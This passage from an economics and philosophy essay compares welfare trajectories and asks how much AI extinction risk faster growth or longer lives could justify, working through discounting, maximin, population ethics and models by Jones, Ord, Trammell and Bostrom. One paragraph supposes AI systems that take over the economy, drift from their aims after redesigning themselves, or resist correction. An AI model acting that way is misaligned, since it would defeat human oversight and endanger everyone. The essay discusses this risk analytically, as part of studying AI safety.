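Welfare could keep rising even if reported life satisfaction stayed flat. In Jones's utility function with γ = 2, if later years count as much as earlier ones, someone who lives to 85 would need more than three times today's consumption to be as well off as someone who lives to 95 at today's consumption. Satisfaction surveys could miss the gain from a longer life entirely, because respondents rate how good their lives are now, not how long they will last.

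### Which paths the data can tell apart

The data so far rule out only the most abrupt changes. Output is not growing explosively, and AI has not caused mass unemployment. If firms could replace most office workers as soon as AI could do a large part of their work, employment would probably be much lower by now. Adoption therefore lags behind capability, which makes a very sudden economic change somewhat less likely while people still have to organise it.

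Most of the other paths look alike early on. A J-curve and a technology with little effect both start with weak productivity growth, while a one-off lift and a lasting acceleration both start with a few good years. If average incomes rise while most workers gain little, the labour share falls, but it was already falling, so a further fall would be hard to attribute to AI.

World GDP per capita grows by between 2.07 and 2.74 percent in 2026 on every path that O'Neill and colleagues drew, including the one that ends in extinction in 2031. One year of growth data is therefore little help in telling which path the world is on. The "intelligence explosion" path would stand out first, with growth of 15 percent in 2027. The "baseline AGI" path would take several more years to separate clearly from ordinary economic fluctuations.

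## How can whole trajectories be compared?

People who agreed on where each AI policy would lead might still disagree about which outcome was best. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for comparing whole trajectories that produce different rankings even in simple cases.

The table shows four paths over ten decades. The population stays the same size, except that everyone on the boom path dies at the end of the fifth decade. The numbers measure welfare rather than income, so they already allow for diminishing marginal utility.

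| Path | Welfare in each decade | Plain sum | Discounted sum | Worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 145 | 57 | 10 |
| Dip | 10, 8, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 | 164 | 54 | 6 |
| Boom | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, then 0 | 150 | 86 | 0 |
| Plateau | 10, then 14 throughout | 136 | 58 | 10 |

In the discounted sum, each decade counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, a discount rate of about 2.2 percent a year. The dip has the largest plain sum and the smallest discounted one. The boom has by far the largest discounted sum, but it comes last if we judge each path by its worst decade.

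### The area under the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, plots the value of humanity at each moment, v(t), against time. Because the vertical axis is value itself, and not technology as in Bostrom's chart, the area under the curve is the value of the whole future:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from now until τ, which equals v̄ · τ

Here τ is how long humanity lasts and v̄ is the average height of the curve. The plain sums in the table above are ten-step versions of this area.

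Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement shifts it left, so humanity reaches every later point a fixed time sooner. A speed-up compresses it, so humanity gets further and further ahead of the original schedule. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage.

| Change | New curve | Change in the value of the future | Example on the steady path |
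|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by time d, end date fixed | v(t + d) | (v_τ − v_0) · d | One decade: +10 |
| Advancement that also brings the end forward | v(t + d) | −v_0 · d | One decade: −10 |
| Speed-up by a factor s, end date fixed | v(s · t) | (v_τ − v̄) · (1 − 1/s) · τ | 10% faster: +5 |
| Speed-up that also brings the end forward | v(s · t) | −v̄ · (1 − 1/s) · τ | 10% faster: −13 |
| Gain of h | v(t) + h | h · τ | 1 unit per decade: +10 |
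| Enhancement by a factor m | m · v(t) | (m − 1) · v̄ · τ | 10% better: +14.5 |

In these formulas, v_0 is the value of humanity now and v_τ is its value at the end. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that work well for small changes.

Advancing the steady path by one decade skips the first decade, worth 10, and adds one worth 20 at the end. But if a dangerous technology ends humanity, progress might bring that end forward by a decade too. People would then lose the first decade without gaining another, which is why Ord doubts that faster progress in all areas is always good.

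The changes also scale differently with the length and height of the trajectory. Suppose the plateau lasted 10,000 decades instead of ten. An advancement of one decade would still add only 4 units, because it would replace a decade at 10 with a decade at 14. A gain of 1 unit per decade would add 10,000 units, and a 10 percent enhancement would add about 14,000. If welfare on the plateau were then 1,400 instead of 14, the enhancement would be worth 100 times as much, while the value of the gain would be unchanged. Speed-ups can scale with both length and height, but they add little on a long plateau because the final level of welfare is hardly above the average.

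Reducing a near-term existential risk works like an enhancement. If the chance of survival rises from 80 to 81 percent, the expected value of the entire future rises by 1.25 percent, however long or good that future is.

Lasting gains and enhancements are hard to achieve, because most improvements would have happened later anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery usually just makes it earlier than somebody else would have. Ord thinks enhancements are most plausible just before a lock-in, when better values could still become permanent.

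The framework requires that we can at least roughly measure value and add it up, that each bit of value belongs to a particular time, and that value counts the same whenever it occurs. The curve doesn't include rights or unbreakable rules, so a policy that violated them could still have the largest area under its curve.

Plain addition also depends heavily on where the count stops. Over ten decades, the boom totals 150 and the steady path 145, even though everyone on the boom path dies halfway through. An eleventh decade at 20 raises the steady path to 165 and leaves the boom at 150. Adding up welfare over only one century in effect gives welfare in later centuries no value.

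### Discounting later welfare

Economists discount the future for two very different reasons, which they usually combine in a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + γ · g

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. The term γ · g reflects diminishing marginal utility. With γ = 2, it is 4 percent a year if growth is 2 percent, and 30 percent if growth is 15 percent. The other term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight the later it comes. Since the four paths are already expressed in terms of welfare, only δ applies to them.

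With discounting, the boom ranks first because its best decades come early. The dip's final decade, at 32, adds only about 4 to its discounted sum, while the boom's second decade adds 16. The plateau ranks slightly above the steady path because it reaches 14 in the second decade, and the steady path does not reach that level until the fifth.

These results don't depend on stopping after ten decades. If every path except the boom continued forever, with the steady path rising by 1 each decade and the dip by 4, the discounted sums would be 70 for the steady path, 82 for the dip and 66 for the plateau. The boom would still come first with 86, so five good decades followed by extinction would count for more than an endless future of rising welfare. Even a much lower discount rate, about 0.3 percent a year, is enough to put the boom ahead of the dip over ten decades.

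Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* surveys the arguments about pure time preference. The basic argument against it is that curing a headache does the same good in any year, if the person and the circumstances are otherwise alike. In another, from the economist Tyler Cowen, Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else's welfare depends on when she lives. The later life is better for Sarah and no worse for anyone else, but with a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) it may count as the worse outcome.

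Discounting also creates a problem with the past. If we apply the same rate backwards, a death in 1800 was far worse than a death today. If we discount only the future, we can expect to regret our choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasure by 60 percent a day but counts past and present pleasure equally. On Monday, he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen the two, as he could have predicted on Monday.

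On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under assumptions that look plausible, giving future welfare full weight would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. The beneficiaries would probably be richer than the savers, which makes this harder to defend than asking the rich to help the poor. But Greaves notes that a higher γ also reduces the saving required. That seems a better response, because it gives less weight to the extra consumption of rich people without counting anyone's welfare for less because they were born later.

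Another defence of discounting starts from the partiality most of us show our own families. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, asks whether a generation may similarly favour those closest to it, and concludes that the idea works best for decisions that concern the whole world community. It is less clear that this supports a constant yearly discount rate, since people 50 generations from now are hardly more closely related to us than people 51 generations from now. Even if parents may put their own children first, it doesn't follow that other children's welfare is worth less.

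Discounting is easier to justify within one person's life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) points out that if welfare consists in getting what one prefers, a preference for enjoying things sooner counts like any other. This argument can't justify discounting between generations, because nobody lives through them all and has a preference about when their own welfare occurs.

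Some economists discount future welfare because, if humanity had an infinite future, total welfare could be infinite on many different paths, and we couldn't use it to rank them. *Intergenerational Equity* (Asheim, 2010) explains that no explicit rule can treat all generations equally, respond to the welfare of each and still rank every pair of infinite paths. Ord avoids this problem by assuming that humanity's future is finite. Greaves cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that even a tiny discount rate would make the sums finite. A rate that small wouldn't change how our four paths rank by plain sum.

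The chance that humanity won't survive is a good reason to give less weight to benefits in the far future. A fixed discount rate represents that chance poorly, because policies on AI could raise or lower it. Ord therefore recommends comparing the possible outcomes and their probabilities directly.

### Judging by the worst-off generation

Rawls's maximin rule, applied to generations, ranks paths by the welfare of the worst-off generation. *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (Solow, 1973) uses it to study how generations should share resources that run out. Among our four paths, the steady path and the plateau tie at 10, while the dip scores 6. A version called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst generation, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks the plateau above the steady path because the plateau's second-worst decade is at 14 and the steady path's is at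 11, even though the steady path has the larger sum and ends at 19.

Maximin protects people from being sacrificed for richer descendants, but it also rules out ordinary saving. If the first generation is the poorest, anything it saves lowers the minimum. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains that without population growth or technical progress, the "just" rate of saving is therefore zero. A poor society would have to stay poor. Rawls knew about this problem and did not apply maximin to generations in this simple way.

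The same problem would arise in a transition to advanced AI. If reorganising the economy lowered welfare from 10 to 9 for one decade and raised it to 3,000 afterwards, maximin would rank staying at 10 forever above this path. This ranking is very hard to accept, at least if the people in the bad decade can still live decently.

Another weakness of maximin is that it gives no reason of its own to avoid a painless extinction, since an empty world contains no badly-off people. The boom scores 0 only because we gave a score of 0 to decades in which nobody is alive. If we leave those decades out, the boom's worst decade scores 10, and leximin ranks it first because its next-worst scores 20.

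### Requiring that welfare never decline

Of the four paths, only the steady path and the plateau never decline. Sustainability is one reason this could matter, even if a declining path might contain more welfare. In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow (1992) defines a sustainable path as one that gives every future generation the option of being as well off as its predecessors. Each generation may use up oil or minerals if it replaces them with something that can produce as much welfare, such as machines or knowledge.

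*Justifying Sustainability* (Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden, 1999) calls a generation's behaviour sustainable if later generations have the option of maintaining its level of welfare forever. A path on which welfare dips can meet this condition. If people in the dip's second decade could have stayed at 10 but chose to invest for their grandchildren, earlier people had left them enough. The path was unsustainable if welfare fell because the first decade had used up what later ones needed.

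Asheim and colleagues then show why a dip would still not be the best choice in a productive economy. They assume that a path is better if some generation gains and none loses, and that swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes a path neither better nor worse. They also assume that a generation better off than the next can postpone its extra welfare, and that investing it in the meantime adds to it.

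This applies to the dip's first two decades, where people could swap 10 then 8 for 8 then 10 and have a little left over. The swap alone makes the path neither better nor worse, and the extra makes it better. The same reasoning works wherever one decade is higher than the next, so no path with a decline can be the best available. The proof requires only a ranking of who is better off, whereas Ord's areas also require us to say by how much.

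However, the proof is about which path to choose when people can postpone welfare, and it can't justify ranking every non-declining path above every declining one. A path of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and then 45 for the remaining five decades declines once, but people on it are much better off than on the plateau in every decade after the first. Preferring the plateau because it never declines would make nearly everyone worse off.

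The assumption about postponement also fails in some of the cases that matter most for AI. People on the boom path can't save some of the fifth decade's 50 for the sixth if a catastrophe kills everyone in between. If mass unemployment causes a dip, the reason might likewise be bad institutions rather than earlier generations consuming too much.

*Sustainable growth* (Asheim, 2016) compares several less rigid rules. One discounts the future only when it is better off than the present, so that people needn't make unlimited sacrifices for richer descendants but can't neglect poorer ones. Another discounts by rank instead of date, giving the worst-off generation full weight, the next-worst slightly less, and so on. If each rank counts 0.8 times as much as the one below it, the plateau scores 58, the steady path 57, the dip 52 and the boom 28. The boom falls from first place to last because its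 five empty decades now get the largest weights.

Asheim finds that both rules produce sustainable growth in every economic model he examines. Ranking generations by how badly off they are is also easier to defend than ranking them by birth date. But under rank discounting, a plan that looks best today may no longer look best to the same planner later, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

### Does the shape itself matter?

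If we reverse the steady path so that it falls from 19 to 10, its sum and worst decade stay the same, but most people would probably still prefer the rising version. Discounting favors the falling path, which scores 72, compared with 57 for the rising one.

The philosopher David Velleman defended a similar preference about individual lives in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). A life that starts badly and improves seems better than one that starts well and deteriorates, even if both contain the same total of good moments. He argues that this is because later events can change what earlier ones mean. Ten unhappy years of marriage may become the foundation of a happy marriage, or they may end in divorce and turn out to have been wasted. So we can't tell which of two lives went better just from how good each year felt at the time.

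This is harder to apply to humanity. In Velleman's example, the person who struggles early is the same person who benefits later, whereas someone who dies in the third decade of the dip gets nothing from the tenth. Descendants might honour that person's sacrifice, but this doesn't reduce the person's loss.

A transition to AI might be quick enough for many people to live through both the fall and the rise in welfare. A child born at the start of the dip who lived to 80 would see welfare fall to 6 and then rise to 24. Someone who was 65 at the start and died at 85 would see only the fall. So if an improving life is better for the person who lives it, this counts in favour of the dip for the young but against it for the old.

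People also care about leaving their children better off. The economist John Roemer, whose work Asheim discusses, uses this to justify requiring growth rather than stability. Roemer's rule requires welfare to grow at a chosen rate forever and then makes the starting level as high as possible. If we require 5 percent growth per decade over our ten decades, the steady path supports a starting level of 10. The plateau supports only 9, because its welfare level of 14 is too low by the last decade to support a higher start. The growth requirement breaks the maximin tie in favour of the steady path.

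If a trajectory's shape has value of its own, we can't say how much a decade is worth without knowing what came before it, so Ord's method of assigning value to each point in time and adding it up fails. But much of the preference for improvement still fits his framework. Hope and pride in progress are part of how well people's lives go, so we can include them in v(t) for the decades when people feel them.

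Any further value of improvement has to be small. Lowering welfare in the steady path's first decade from 10 to 5 would make the rise steeper, but it would harm the people alive then and help nobody. Improvement is a reasonable way to choose between paths that are otherwise about equally good, but we shouldn't make anyone worse off to get it.

### People who do not exist yet

On the total view, the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare across everyone who ever lives. Extra people with good lives make a future better, and extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents so many such lives. Critics object that a vast population with lives barely worth living could then be better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the "repugnant conclusion". For example, 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each would have a larger total than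 8 billion with 10 each.

Averaging over everyone who ever lives avoids that result, but it can favor extinction. If each decade has its own population of the same size, average welfare is 30 on the boom path and less than 17 on the others, because generations that are never born don't lower the average. Ord's framework excludes this view because, under it, the value of adding a person today would depend on how well off people were centuries ago. The framework does allow a version that averages welfare at each moment and adds up the results over time.

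A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. To see how it ranks the four paths, suppose that an eighth of today's population dies at the end of each decade, so that all of them have died after 80 years, except that in the boom everyone still alive dies at the end of the fifth decade. Weighting each decade by the fraction of present people who live through it gives these totals.

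| Path | All people | People alive at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 145 | 55.5 |
| Dip | 164 | 46.5 |
| Boom | 150 | 100 |
| Plateau | 136 | 59 |

The order in the last column is the same as with discounting, but for a different reason. A year of welfare in the seventh decade counts fully if it belongs to someone alive today, but the decade gets less weight overall because fewer of today's people are still alive then. If AI led to much longer lives, today's people would live through more of the later decades and the dip would score better. The boom's score includes the harm of dying early, since three-eighths of today's people would otherwise have lived into the sixth decade.

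This view fits the common belief that we owe more to actual people than to possible ones. But it gives no weight to misery that starts after everyone now alive has died. If welfare on the plateau fell to −50 in the ninth and tenth decades, leaving people with lives much worse than nothing, the plateau would still score 59.

Also counting future people who will be born whatever we do would do little to fix this. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody would exist on both of two very different paths. Parfit called this the "non-identity problem". Because of it, even people who reject the total view need some reason to care about the welfare of people whose existence depends on our choices.

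### Inequality within each decade

Like average income, a single number per decade doesn't show how welfare is distributed. The plateau's 14 might mean that everyone is at 14, or that nine-tenths of people are still at 10 and the rest are at 50. In the second case, most people gain nothing from the transition.

Greaves notes that standard models of discounting assume everyone alive at a given time has the same consumption. One alternative is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off. A simple version takes the square root of each person's welfare before averaging. The unequal plateau is then as good as one where everybody has 12.6, and its discounted sum falls from 58 to 54. That is below the steady path's 57, if people on that path are equal. The leximin ranking also changes if we compare individuals rather than generations, because the worst-off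 people on the unequal plateau never rise above 10.

Egalitarians go further and hold that inequality is bad in itself. Ord's framework can account for this too, by lowering v(t) when people living at the same time have very unequal lives. But it can't easily account for inequality between people living at different times, since that would again make the value of one decade depend on another.

Economic models often use γ to represent attitudes to all of these differences and to risk. Greaves notes that these attitudes are separate. A single value of γ cannot describe someone who objects strongly to a neighbour being ten times richer, is happy for their great-grandchildren to be ten times richer, and is still willing to gamble.

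## How much risk of extinction would a higher path justify?

Advanced AI might make growth much faster, but it might also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the answer could be 2 percent or 33 percent, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

### Jones's rule

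Suppose consumption grows at a rate g for as long as people use an advanced AI, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. (In the Ramsey formula, δ stood for pure time preference.) After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). People then stop using the AI and consume c forever. Expected welfare is

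e^(−δT) · N · u(c) / ρ

where N is the population, u(c) the utility of a year of life and ρ the discount rate.

One more year of use raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g · c · u′(c) to each person's yearly utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing all of u(c). Another year is worthwhile as long as

g · c · u′(c) ≥ δ · u(c)

Population and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. Dividing both sides by δ · c · u′(c) gives the point at which to stop:

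u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 for the average American today and rises as people get richer. The right side is the growth AI offers per unit of extinction risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the right side equals 10, so people should use the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

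| γ | Value of a year of life | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start, whatever the value of γ. The same is true for any yearly risk above a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent.

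Accepting a 33 percent risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption raises expected yearly utility only from 6 to 6.7. Utility would reach 10 if humanity survived, but the chance of survival is two-thirds. Stopping after 20 years would give 6.5 with an 18 percent risk, so the second 20 years nearly double the risk for a small further gain. With γ = 2, even the best gamble raises expected utility only from 6 to about 6.1.

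### Infinite consumption and longer lives

The simple model overstates the benefit of AI by assuming that consumption would never grow without it. In a fuller version, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and that adopting AI carries a one-time extinction risk. Everyone has a 1 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes in any year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, and AI might halve that chance. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

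| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little utility when γ is 2 or 3, because utility is already near its upper bound. Ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap without risking extinction.

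Longer life has no such ceiling. The model effectively discounts the future at 2 percent a year, 1 percent for impatience and 1 percent for the chance of dying. At that rate, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 full years of life. Halving mortality cuts the rate to 1.5 percent and raises the total to 67. A 25 percent risk of immediate death would bring it back to 50, so a person should accept any risk below 25 percent in exchange for halved mortality, even with no extra consumption.

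This result assumes medical advances that double life expectancy to 200 years. The forecasting panel expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be only ten years higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. By the same calculation, a ten-year gain would justify an extinction risk of only about 6 percent, even if it came immediately.

Giving more weight to the far future can raise or lower the tolerated risk. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the tolerated risk falls towards zero as discounting disappears, because extinction would destroy an endless future. If AI halves mortality, Jones finds that a very low discount rate raises the tolerated risk above 90 percent, even with γ = 3. This calculation holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and it counts all the extra people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling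 lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

The 50 percent figure is easier to defend than the 90 percent figure, but both assume that medicine would never make the same advances without AI. If medicine would make them a century later, forgoing AI would only slightly reduce total welfare over a very long future.

### When extinction comes later

A takeover by AI might not kill people at once. Systems that ran the economy could look after people at first and then change as they redesigned themselves. They could also keep following an early, mistaken idea of what is good for people and resist correction. If such systems had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned from the start, and otherwise a 10 percent chance of going wrong later, the total risk would be 19 percent. Nearly half of that risk would come from systems that were aligned at first.

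In Jones's fuller model, extinction is much easier to accept if it is delayed. With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent a year followed by certain extinction after about 150 years is worth as much as ordinary growth forever. With γ = 1, 77 years is enough. These figures make sense for a person who expects to be dead by then, but they are a poor guide to what humanity should do because they give almost no weight to anyone born later.

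If the risk is immediate, the same model justifies a large sacrifice of consumption for safety. If AI has raised growth to 10 percent a year and there is a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, someone with γ = 2 would give up 80 percent of consumption in every future year to remove that chance, and someone with γ = 1 would give up two-thirds. The 80 percent sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because at that growth rate consumption would return to today's level in about 16 years.

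With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, going without transformative AI is better if the immediate risk exceeds 4.9 percent and nobody can reduce it. If people can reduce it, the choice also depends on what that would cost.

### Paying to make AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much safety is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

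The right amount to spend also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, the extinction risk over the next decade is 1 percent, and half of that is avoidable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The optimal amount in this case is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Across ten million runs with different inputs, the optimal amount averages 8.1 percent and is zero in a third of the runs.

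These recommendations look far too high on Jones's own figures. Jones estimates that removing all of the avoidable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with the utility of a single year's consumption. If we count the full cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys a reduction in risk worth only about 40 cents, so a selfish person would spend nothing.

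Large spending can still be justified if the danger is greater. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Counting future generations would raise that figure. The first few billion dollars might also fund unusually promising research and do far more good than the model's formula allows.

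People may not spend even what is in their own interest. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in avoiding it. In Jones's model, by contrast, a larger avoidable risk makes safety spending more valuable. Both effects are plausible. People have a reason to pay for protection against a danger they believe is avoidable, but that protection is worth less if they also face dangers they can't avoid.

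### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's gamble, humanity is safe if it stops. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a world where dangerous technologies already exist. Living with nuclear weapons, for example, carries some risk every year, which the paper calls state risk. If a dangerous stage of development carries a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the total risk is 22 percent if the stage lasts 50 years and 12 percent if faster progress shortens it to 25. Stopping partway would leave the yearly risk in place until a catastrophe eventually happened.

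Speed helps in this way only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could make them so. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they sacrifice a larger share of their potential consumption for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people keep. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society that held consumption constant and put all further gains into safety would face less and less risk. In the best plan, the risk first rises with technology and then falls as people spend more on protection. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

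Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1, the yearly risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, which is too slow to keep the sum of the yearly risks from growing without limit. The attitude that leads people to refuse most of Jones's gambles therefore also leads them to spend enough on safety to have that chance.

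The benefit of speed can be small. In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner with γ = 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. If moving faster added 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, that would more than cancel the gain.

Haste matters more when the danger comes from creating something new, a danger Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Jones's gamble involves this kind of risk. If every new AI system carries a fixed risk, developing the same systems faster doesn't change the total. But if doubling the pace leaves so little time for testing that the yearly risk quadruples, the total risk doubles, even though the dangerous period is half as long. Safety policy can sometimes make acceleration beneficial here too, particularly if one measure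 protects against several dangers at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one for speeding up AI, because their result requires progress in protective technologies too. A faster race to build AI could bring the danger sooner without speeding up the defences.

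The argument also relies on governments choosing sensible safety policies. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of losing to a rival can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result. The objection is particularly strong for AI, since governments and companies already treat it as a race.

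### Where the estimates are weakest

Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent yearly risks as "completely made up". They illustrate how the model works, but applying it requires a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, both risks would be acceptable at γ = 2, but the experts' estimate would be too high at γ = 3.

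The growth rate is just as uncertain. Economists in the main survey expected GDP to grow 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. If consumption per person grew at only that rate, the tolerated risk would fall to 2 percent at γ = 2 and 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The experts' estimate would then exceed the tolerated risk in both cases, while the superforecasters' would remain below it.

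The danger may also depend on what people do before they take the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose safety research makes every later system less dangerous. In the scenario, which uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the risk of losing control of AI is 75 percent if development goes at full speed. Doing enough safety research first cuts this to 8 percent. Nobody knows how productive such research would be, but a one-time choice between accepting a fixed risk and giving up AI leaves out the possibility of reducing the risk first. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall might be better, and Bostrom has since built a model of when to stop waiting.

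The value of being alive is another weak point in the models. Because Jones bases the scale on American attitudes to risk, utility at γ = 2 falls to zero, the same level as death, at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. Huge numbers of people live on less, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. The model may describe a typical American reasonably well, but we can't apply it unchanged to everyone whom extinction would kill.

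The acceptable extinction risk can depend more on the consumption level at which utility is set to zero than on any forecast. Suppose γ is still 2, but utility reaches zero at one dollar a year. Someone who consumes $40,000 is then so close to the maximum possible utility that 10 percent growth would justify an extinction risk of less than one in 100,000, compared with 4.9 percent in Jones's version. So when a calculation finds almost any risk unacceptable, this choice may be the reason. Jones's version has the advantage of matching what Americans pay to avoid danger.

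Treating humanity as a single average person also hides disagreement between richer and poorer people over how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, a person whose own consumption grew by 10 percent a year would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent if they started at half the average American's consumption, but less than 0.8 percent if they started at twice the average. If owners of capital received nearly all the gains, a worker whose income stayed the same would have no economic reason to accept any risk, unless AI also brought better health or useful free services.

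Population size cancels out of Jones's rule only because the calculation treats extinction as many individual deaths. It counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. On the total view, they are right if the future could contain many good lives, and the tolerated risk should be much lower. On a person-affecting view, the two cases are closer to equally bad.

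### Who gets to take the gamble?

The entrepreneurs who decide how fast to develop AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person, Jones warns in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. These entrepreneurs also stand to receive an unusually large share of the profits, while almost all of the deaths would be other people's. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore take too much risk even if its leaders were as cautious as everyone else.

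A gamble can have a positive expected value for the average person even if people haven't agreed to it. A patient may choose an operation with a 25 percent chance of death in the hope of a much longer life, but a surgeon may not perform it on somebody who refuses. Developers of a technology that could cause extinction would make that choice for everyone, including children and people in countries with no say over the companies involved.

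Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because a single person could then block a cure that millions needed. Societies already impose some risks, such as those from air pollution and nuclear power, without unanimous agreement. But voters can change those policies after an accident, and victims can sometimes claim compensation. Neither is possible after extinction. There is therefore a strong case for giving the decision to governments that answer to the people at risk, and for requiring better evidence of safety than would satisfy the developer.

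## Would delaying advanced AI leave people better or worse off?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could soon cure most diseases and slow ageing, a year's delay might mean tens of millions more deaths. If AI also raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a year's delay would leave incomes about 7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, for as long as the fast growth lasted. Poorer countries, which may get the technology late anyway, would wait even longer.

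A delay could also save lives by giving researchers time to make AI safer. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Assuming AI would otherwise have saved everyone who dies during the wait, a one-year delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The dispute is largely about whether safety research could achieve that reduction year after year, and whether only the lives of people now alive should count.

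### Now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view and asks what would give people now alive the longest and best lives. These people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus a median age just over 30. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

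If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) · 1,400 is more than 40, so when x is below 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The table gives the highest risk that meets this condition.

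| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom rejects the common comparison of developing advanced AI to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The surgery comparison correctly reflects that the people involved will also die if nothing is done. But human extinction, unlike a patient's death in surgery, would leave no one behind.

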